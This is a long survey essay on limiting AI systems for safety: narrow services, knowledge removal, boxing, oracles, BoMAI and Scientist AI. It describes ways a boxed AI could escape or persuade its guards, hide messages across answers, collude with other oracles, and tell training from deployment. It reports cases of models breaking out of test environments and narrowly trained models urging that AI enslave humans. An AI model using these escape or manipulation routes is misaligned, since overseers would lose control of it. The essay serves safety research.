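In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that developers should not build systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He worries least about systems with only one of these, such as an auction bot that acts alone, a small language model that can discuss anything, or AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but need much more care. He would permit all three together only after people had learned how to control such a system and had collectively decided to build it.

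Like Drexler, Aguirre would get broad abilities by combining parts. Some parts might be opaque, but none would come close to general human ability, and they would communicate in ways people could follow, even if this was less efficient. He also suggests intermediate designs. For example, a developer could use half its computing budget for general training and half for a small range of skills, which would produce a system that is superhuman in a few areas and near-human elsewhere.

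People would make the important decisions. When a system acted alone, its developer would have to state the probability of a given failure and justify the estimate. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can eventually provide that justification, as it already can for short programs with simple properties.

He believes that tools like these could deliver almost everything people want from AI. The world already has nuclear physicists, for instance, so giving them better instruments can advance nuclear physics. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

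Aguirre also acknowledges weaknesses in the proposal. Pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and a very general, very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Narrow systems can also be dangerous in human hands, so he would regulate an expert virology system more strictly than its narrowness alone would suggest.

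### Whether the parts can stay narrow

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares doubts that Drexler's approach of dividing the work among separate services gets rid of the alignment problem. If the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, Soares argues, they will be too weak to matter. If they have it, at least one will contain a general system, which developers will have to align just as they would an undivided one.

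His second objection, which applies even if the dilemma fails, is that other developers will not divide their systems. He expects an undivided system to gain abilities rapidly and end the world before people with narrow tools can prevent it. He classes the proposal as an attempt to get around the alignment problem rather than solve it. An avoidance plan is meant to do that, but it has to work before someone else builds a general system.

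In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) treats the dilemma as a matter of degree. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Unlike Soares's version, this leaves open that an intermediate level of power might work.

Ngo is doubtful mainly because many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his essay, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A learned system might well have internal parts, but people probably wouldn't understand what each part did, and Drexler's proposal requires each part to perform a known task. If any useful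 computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be a service, even though the brain as a whole is a general agent.

Combining services also takes skill. Someone has to choose services for an unfamiliar job, check the results and change the plan when something fails. An AI system that does this needs broad knowledge and has to follow projects over long periods, so it may be the general agent that the design was supposed to avoid. Drexler could divide the coordinator into services as well, but it is unclear whether the divided coordinator would work well enough to compete.

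People could coordinate the services themselves, but Ngo expects companies to replace them for the sake of efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve the strategy one AI system recommends or the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then merge the systems and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

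Ngo accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He thinks AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do everything. For example, a model could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do. He also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. But he worries that agents with a more efficient internal structure would later outcompete the services.

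One of Soares's colleagues at MIRI suspects that a narrow system could, in principle, perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, or match a good scientist across a whole field, without being able to reason about the other sciences. But he strongly expects people to first build general reasoners that can do these things. Like Soares, he takes human evolution as evidence for this. To design a narrow surgeon, engineers would have to know which abilities surgery needs and which it doesn't, but they can train a general system without working this out.

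Language models have so far supported this view more than Drexler's original picture. A single model can translate, write code, summarise and answer medical questions. By 2023, Drexler had acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still considered the larger idea sound, because developers make general models cheaper and more reliable by adapting them to particular roles through further training and instructions.

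This defence makes his proposal easier to carry out but weakens its protection. A general model that a company uses only to answer billing questions has a narrow job, but it keeps its other abilities. Drexler has since argued for "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to separate AI systems. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) writes that Drexler now sees AI as an ecology that needs institutions to direct it. In these versions, safety comes mainly from how people arrange and check the systems. That could work, but the individual systems would no longer be narrow in the sense that protects people from an agent with bad aims.

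### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if developers can build narrow tools, they may not want to keep them as tools. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car along that route.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will win on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose people account for a fraction h of the time a task takes, and AI makes the rest s times as fast. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

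1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

People may also start to make the results worse. In advanced chess, where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. According to Gwern, people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Overseers who rarely need to intervene also lose the skill to do so.

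According to the argument about intelligence, an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. It can also do better whenever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when to act. Acting often helps with learning. For example, researchers can answer a question with fewer patients if they adjust a medical trial to early results than if they follow a fixed plan. A neural network can learn more efficiently if it chooses which examples to learn from, how much computation to use on each, and when to look something up.

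The plans that tools recommend are a third source of pressure. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The tool could recommend this without wanting freedom. To keep it a tool, its user would have to notice the recommendation and reject a plan that looked better than the alternatives.

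*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, whatever the engineers intend. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. It also points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

Some critics of Gwern's argument reply that tools and agents will specialise rather than compete. Training a very large model to predict existing data is an efficient way to produce intelligence, so most of the intelligence could be in a static model that pursues no goals, and much smaller agents could call on it when they need to act. People may still build agents, but those agents could remain weak on their own. That would help only if people kept control of the agents' access to the large model.

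Gwern's argument about intelligence also uses the word "action" for very different things. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine is acting in his sense, but it gains no power over anything outside the computer. A developer could permit such internal choices and still forbid the system to send messages or spend money. The economic argument is harder to answer because it concerns the actions outside the computer that make agents valuable.

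Drexler replies that companies would gain little from a unified agent if services could provide the same results, and that human guidance helps a product do what its users want. This is plausible for product design, where customers' opinions partly define success, but less so for trading or cyber defence, where the fastest system wins. Aguirre proposes that governments change the incentives by limiting computing power. He argues that such limits would make modular systems more practical, since companies could no longer get the same abilities by training one enormous network. This answers Soares's second objection only if the limits apply to nearly everyone, and Ngo thinks people should not rely on that much international coordination.

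Carlsmith stands between Aguirre and his critics. He thinks many designs may avoid the usual concerns about AI systems seeking power and could, in principle, provide many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes, and he warns advocates of restraint against playing them down.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the trade-offs. People who approve every step keep close control but lose most of the speed. If they approve only one step in a hundred, they lose much less speed, but the system makes the other ninety-nine decisions alone. A developer could choose any point between these, and competition would tend to push developers to give the system more autonomy.

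### Leaving knowledge out

Many of these arguments depend on whether abilities can be separated. If competence in chemistry always came with competence in deception, nobody could build an AI system limited to chemistry. Researchers have tested separability mostly for knowledge of particular subjects, by keeping that knowledge out of a model, confining it to one part of the model, or removing it after training.

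The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text on dangerous biology. A keyword list first flagged suspicious documents. A trained classifier could then check them, so that harmless documents containing the same words could stay in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

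The filtered models scored close to chance on a test related to biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Methods that suppress knowledge after ordinary training had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

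This is good evidence that developers can keep a general model ignorant of one technical subject. But the filtered models could still reason about the missing information if it appeared in their input. Some abilities would also be much harder to filter out. Specialist virology appears in a small and fairly recognisable set of documents, but people plan, persuade and deceive one another in novels, news reports, emails and history books, so a developer who removed all of that would have little text left.

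### Confining knowledge to one part of a network

Filtering also depends on finding the relevant documents, and a classifier will miss some. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the documents in and controlling where the network stores what it learns from them. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust every parameter after every example. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask m, which depends on the example x:

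θ ← θ − η m(x) ∇L(θ).

The example changes parameters whose mask is 1 as usual and leaves those whose mask is 0 unchanged. A developer could let texts about virology adjust only a designated part of the network, then delete that part when training ends.

The researchers removed knowledge of forest stories from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and knowledge of virology from a 700-million-parameter model. The method worked even when they had labelled only some of the relevant examples. Once the designated part began to handle a subject, it tended to also absorb what the network learned from unlabelled examples. Deleting that part damaged the rest of the model somewhat, so they briefly retrained the model to repair it.

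In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some articles were mislabeled, their method removed more biology than either data filtering or the earlier version of gradient routing did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method, which adjusts a finished model to suppress what it knows.

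Tolerance of labelling errors matters because nobody can label a large model's training data perfectly, and larger models may learn more from the few documents that labelling misses. But these experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones. They also removed subjects that people already know how to identify. Routing a tendency to plan or deceive into a removable part would require someone to label examples of it, and the network might need the same machinery for its legitimate work.

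### Cutting a general model down

Developers who already have a general model may prefer to remove abilities from it. This is difficult because a model can stop displaying an ability without losing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in an idealised case by training a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The knowledgeable model learned to behave like the other, but a little further training brought the ability back.

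Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, worked better when the student started without the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the ability in the original model, then partly randomised a copy and trained it to imitate the suppressed model. More randomisation made the removal last longer, but rebuilding the abilities they wanted to keep then took more computing power. In small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters, removal at the strongest setting was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing power as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

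Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the opposite task of keeping one skill and discarding the rest. They first asked whether a developer could train a narrow model directly. In an artificial task, a network read a string of zeros and ones and had to determine whether certain positions contained an odd number of ones. Some versions of the task combined several simpler ones. Networks trained only on the combined versions struggled to learn them, while networks also trained on the simple versions learned them much faster, because the difficult skill depended on the simpler ones.

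They then tried to extract a skill from Llama 3.2, a general language model with about 1 billion parameters. They aimed to keep its ability to predict Python code and prune (delete) the parts that ability did not need. Different skills shared components, so the parts used for Python could not be cleanly separated from the rest. Adding a penalty during training pushed the useful skill into fewer components and weakened the others, which made pruning more effective. Pruning followed by retraining could produce a good small model more efficiently than distillation. Because skills overlap, however, a pruned model may keep fragments of the abilities the developer meant to remove. This work also provides less evidence than the filtering experiments about how long the losses last.

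These results give some support to Soares's colleague, who expects the general system to come first. If a difficult skill requires broad practice, the easiest way to build a narrow expert may be to train a general model and cut it down. The general model must then stay below the danger level, at least until the cutting is finished, or the developer will have created the danger they meant to avoid. The artificial task shows that a skill can depend on broad practice, but not how common this is among the skills people care about.

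### When narrow training has broad effects

Drexler's later defence relies on adapting general models to bounded roles. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of requests for code answered with programs that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

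The model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or praised dictators. On a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The code alone did not explain this, because the same flawed programs did not produce the effect when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users.

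In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why bad behaviour learned in one subject spreads to others. They trained models to give bad medical advice and could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured making the models broadly harmful, a simpler solution that fitted the examples more efficiently and held up better when the parameters were slightly changed.

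Broad effects can also be useful. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model. This is reassuring about accidents that developers notice, but it also confirms that training on one subject changes parts of the model that affect its behaviour on many others.

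None of these experiments gave a model new skills, so they do not show that a narrow system will become general. They are evidence about general models used for narrow jobs. Training such a model to be a ruthless negotiator may change how it behaves when it writes code, and tests confined to negotiation would not detect the change. A system that never learned to code would not carry this risk, which is a reason to prefer a system with narrow abilities to a general model given a narrow job.

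### Which tasks suit a narrow system

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, shows how much a truly narrow system can achieve. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, doing in a short time what could take a laboratory months or years, but it cannot hold a conversation. Aguirre notes that it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would put AlphaFold at about 2 × 10²⁰.

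Several features of the problem made this possible. The task is always to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Biologists had spent decades determining protein shapes by experiment, which provided training examples, and they could check new predictions the same way. The connection between sequence and shape also follows from physics and evolution, so a system can learn it without knowing why people want the predictions.

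Other valuable problems share these features, including some in weather forecasting and materials design. A system can be very useful for one of these problems while having almost no ability in any area that matters for escape. Soares's dilemma is weakest here, since AlphaFold is neither irrelevant nor secretly general.

Developing a drug, by contrast, requires researchers to decide which protein to target, which may depend on an odd result in an unrelated disease. They also have to judge whether a molecule that works in a dish will work in a patient, design a trial that doctors can run and regulators will accept, and work out what went wrong when the trial fails. Each step changes what the next one should be. Narrow systems can speed up several of these steps, but the researchers who connect them need the broad understanding that Ngo found he could not divide.

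At present, people can supply that understanding, which is how AlphaFold contributes to medicine. This keeps the AI systems narrow, but the work can go only as fast as people can think. If predicting structures takes a tenth of the time a project needs, even an instant and perfect predictor makes the project only about 11% faster. Bigger gains require tools for the other steps too, and deciding what to do next is the hardest step to hand to a narrow tool.

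## Can restricting what a system sees and says make it safe?

Boxing restricts a system's connections so that it can affect the world only through a channel that people guard. In the strictest versions, people also control what information goes in. Unlike a narrow system, which lacks the skills to escape, a boxed system keeps its skills. If boxing worked, a developer could therefore ask one system about chemistry, economics and medicine without having to separate its useful abilities from its dangerous ones.

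Most boxing proposals concern oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle cannot send money or operate a laboratory robot, but people consult it because they intend to act on its answers. A bank uses predictions of default to decide which loans to refuse, and a government may use a forecast of an epidemic to decide whether to close schools. Because useful answers change what people do, an oracle with its own aims could choose answers that lead people to advance those aims.

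### Short answers and hidden answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes worst-case assumptions about such a system. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and sits in a box with no leaks. At least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, perhaps through blackmail, bribery or advice with unnoticed side effects, and release would earn it more reward than anything else. If its answers are unrestricted, it will give that one. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle were surprisingly successful at persuading a human guard to let them out. This is weak evidence about AI systems, but it suggests that a human guard offers little protection.

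One remedy is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. A choice among N answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the information in a single yes or no, so a choice among 1,000 answers carries at most about 10 bits. That is enough to pick out one of 1,000 chemical compounds for testing, but it is about as much information as two random letters of the alphabet, which is too little to make an argument. People would estimate the length in bits of the shortest harmful message and keep the list short enough that a choice from it carries fewer bits.

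This limit holds regardless of the oracle's goals, but it applies to one answer at a time. An oracle that optimized for its future rewards could spell out a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require myopic training, which treats each answer as a single step.

Several oracles could also each supply part of a message. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If people can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when it works.

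Some short answers are hard to score. If an oracle picks a research project and people fund it, they won't find out whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results, which roughly doubles the cost.

A short answer can also be self-fulfilling. If asked which share price will rise most next week, an oracle could name a company whose price would jump once investors heard the forecast. Low-bandwidth oracles are therefore best suited to questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

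Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence people. After the oracle has answered, a random event determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do see it, but only after they have shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the answer stays hidden from everyone, an automatic process waits to see what happens in the world, and the oracle earns a score for accuracy. Its reward is

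R = I × S(F, o).

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it had to predict, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The score S could be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Only hidden answers affect the oracle's reward, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by persuading a reader.

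To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stays hidden, a company earns a fixed base profit b. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7b + 0.6o, where o is the forecast. A company with a base profit of 6 and a public forecast of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

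An oracle scored on its public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, but publishing it would have inflated the profit. The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6. In the experiment, its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

Users therefore get an accurate answer to a slightly different question, which may be the better one for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. A forecast of the damage a flood would do if nobody read the forecast shows readers what they need to prevent.

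The drawbacks are lost answers and slow learning. If the oracle's operators hide 1 percent of answers, the oracle gets a training signal only from those questions, so collecting 1,000 training examples would take about 100,000 questions. Someone must also find out the truth in each hidden case. If the question was whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment without having seen the prediction. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only within the oracle's planning model, so users need not lose real answers.

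The counterfactual design works only if the oracle pursues the reward. Training can reward an aim without instilling it, which was also a problem for MONA. An oracle that had come to care about the outside world could use its long public answers to influence readers. It would risk only a poor score in the rare cases when an answer stayed hidden, and not even that if it could predict those cases. The low-bandwidth oracle gives better protection against bad aims, but its answers contain much less information. Developers could combine the two designs and accept the drawbacks of both.

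### An agent in a sealed room

Many tasks require a conversation rather than a single answer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that works with a human operator over many steps. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

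BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward within the current episode only. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode are final. Power in the outside world therefore can't increase its reward, even if it can work out how to get that power.

Cohen and colleagues prove a performance theorem and a safety theorem for BoMAI. The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes but does so less often as the agent has less to learn. According to the performance theorem, as the number of episodes grows without limit, the agent's expected reward per episode becomes at least as high as the mentor's, with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of its environment and of the mentor's behaviour. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider an enormous set of possible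 worlds, such as every world a computer program could describe, so no real computer could run the agent.

The safety theorem addresses a gap in the intuitive argument. The agent might model its reward as whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all of the agent's observations.

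Cohen and colleagues make the agent prefer simpler models of what happens during an episode. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens between the agent's actions and its rewards, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at one half, 20 extra cells cut the weight by a factor of about a million. A model that tracks outside events during the episode should need more cells than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens.

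Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence they offer is only loosely related to this assumption. They found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

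"Eventually" could be a long time. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, since operators could deliberately teach it about the door, but *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still has only informal arguments about the early period.

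The proofs also assume that the room stays sealed and the barrier works as its designers intended. OpenAI and Anthropic gave reason to doubt this when both reported that agents they were testing in 2026 had reached computer systems outside their intended limits. The incidents do not test the incentives of BoMAI or of either oracle, because those agents had tools and network connections, and nobody had designed their goals to stop at the end of an episode.

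Controlling what a system sees may not keep it ignorant either. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. A model may also be able to detect when people interfere with its internal activity. Researchers at LawZero, a Canadian AI safety non-profit, disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as they read a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell training from use regardless of the text it receives. An oracle that can do this could behave well only during training.

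Even if BoMAI has no goals in the outside world, it earns reward for convincing its operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this a dangerous failure, because people can discover the mistake and try again. In the next episode, they could ask for the best argument against the previous proposal, and become better judges with each round. This approach works when people can test a proposal on a small scale, but it is less reassuring if acting on a bad answer does irreversible damage, since an agent indifferent to the outside world has no reason to prevent harm there.

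### Asking a predictor for the right document

A system that only made predictions and had no aims would have no reason to deceive anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers whether language models could be such systems. It compares a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will record, with the process that collects text from the internet in place of the camera. A prompt is then a condition on the prediction. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next.

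When given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed, as a typical article with that title might. When the title was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on alignment, the model claimed to provide a solution. Users could try to get good research this way by asking for documents that good human researchers would write, perhaps years from now.

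The danger is that a powerful AI with bad aims might have written the document. The predicted future may contain such systems, and an accurate predictor would reproduce their writing. Asking for a document that humans are unlikely to write makes AI authorship more likely. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 100 chance to humans publishing a modest advance this year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to a hidden AI publishing a fake one. If such a document appears, there is about a 0.1% chance that the AI wrote it. The chance that humans will publish a complete solution to alignment might be only 1 in a million. If the chance of a fake stays the same, the chance that the AI wrote the document rises to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Hubinger and colleagues expect more ambitious requests to be more dangerous.

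Self-fulfilling predictions are a further problem. A model's own predictions have no effect on the outcomes in historical text, so training on that text doesn't teach it whether to account for its influence or ignore it. If it accounts for its influence, it may look for a prediction that stays true once people have read it. For example, it might forecast that a share price will fall, and its users would sell and make the price fall. They may sell even if they would all prefer the price to rise, because each is better off selling. A model that chose among such predictions for accuracy would favour worlds that are easy to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

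They consider three remedies and find problems with each:

- Users could commit themselves to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask what happens in that case. This resembles the counterfactual oracle. But the model might suspect that an AI had tampered with the generator, or expect other AI systems to work out its prediction and pass it on.
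- They could ask only about the past, which no prediction can change. But the model knows that it exists, and it might steer its account of the past towards its own creation.
- Developers could try to train a model that never considers the effects of its predictions. But those effects can travel by many routes, and nobody knows how to list them all or ensure that training produces such a model.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users will probably have to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI. That restricts what users can learn, and such worlds may become harder to specify convincingly as AI systems write more of the internet. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so their method is better suited to a model that has only learned to predict text than to the products companies sell. Even so,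 in 2023 they considered the method the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, wants to train a predictor differently from the start. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the idea by dividing agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act). They would pursue intelligence and limit the other two.

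*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Training begins by separating claims from facts. If a newspaper prints that a vaccine is safe, the training data record that the newspaper made this claim on that date. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as observed facts. The predictor then treats "the vaccine is safe" as a hypothesis that might explain why people said what they did. Users can ask whether the vaccine is safe, rather than what a person would write about it. When the training text contains threats or pleas for survival, the predictor learns to explain them instead of imitating them.

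The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would give a statement after seeing a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens because of the predictor's answers may influence its training. Developers may add later events to a new dataset for a future training run, but they may not choose between versions according to how their published predictions turned out. This rules out the kind of outer loop that taught Krueger and colleagues' agents to plan ahead. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, since they normally keep whichever version does best with customers.

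Bengio and colleagues handle self-fulfilling predictions by treating publication as an event with consequences of its own. They look for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, publishing q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y, given the information x. A published forecast must still be the predictor's forecast once it has taken the effects of publication into account. Applied to the invented company with a base profit of 6, the same rule gives a forecast of 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle gives 6.

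Some questions have more than one answer that would be accurate if published. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. Accuracy therefore cannot settle which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code outside the predictor. This code follows written rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The choice still affects the world, but people can inspect the rules behind it.

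The same outside code contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated likelihood of harm by more than a set factor. Because the predictor evaluates its own answers, one with a hidden aim could get dangerous answers released by underestimating the harm.

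Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups by similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

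They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgments about each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

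But without independence, there is much less reason to think R is so small. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its judgments, so one learned tendency to underrate a certain kind of harm could cause all 10,000 errors together, much as training on insecure code changed models' answers on unrelated subjects. In the extreme case, if the errors always occurred together, the share would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small, because training never rewards harmful outcomes. But a harmful tendency could arise as a side effect of something that training does reward, and they acknowledge that their argument has to assume such accidents are limited.

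Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none would not prove the claim. Bengio and colleagues have not yet tested the whole design experimentally. They describe what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but they do not provide such a program. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

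LawZero's announcement of this work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for the predictor, because the errors that would make it dangerous also make it less accurate. But a predictor that withholds risky answers and takes no actions will be less useful than an agent for many jobs. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Users could then trust its confident answers but might not get one when they needed it.

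### Which answers people can use

Boxing reduces a system's usefulness least when people can check its answers without trusting it. Chemists can test a compound that an oracle has picked from a list of 1,000, and a bad choice wastes only one test. A mathematical proof is far too long for a 10-bit channel, but a simple program could read it and tell people only whether it is valid. They could then learn that the theorem is true without reading the proof. Even an extremely intelligent oracle could be useful in this way.

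People can check other answers only by waiting years or by acting on them. Economists can score a forecast of next month's inflation soon enough to train a counterfactual oracle, but not advice on how to organise an economy over the next 50 years. An operator could reward BoMAI for that advice immediately, but only based on how convincing it sounded.

A short answer can matter as much as a long one. The question "Is this new model safe to release?" has a one-bit answer, which leaves no room for a hidden message, but a false yes could be disastrous. A counterfactual oracle could learn to answer such questions only if developers sometimes released the model and waited to see what happened. BoMAI would learn to give whichever answer its operator found more convincing. Neither system's answer is useful unless people already have good reason to trust it.

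LawZero intends Scientist AI to serve as a monitor that judges whether other AI systems' actions are likely to cause harm and blocks those that are. Developers could test such a monitor on small harms, where its mistakes would be tolerable. For irreversible harms, they would have to rely on its record with smaller ones and on the argument that its errors are not coordinated.

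## Is there a decisive task that a limited system could do?

Even a perfectly safe oracle would not stop other developers from building dangerous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that people could use a sponge if they only wanted an object that does nothing dangerous.

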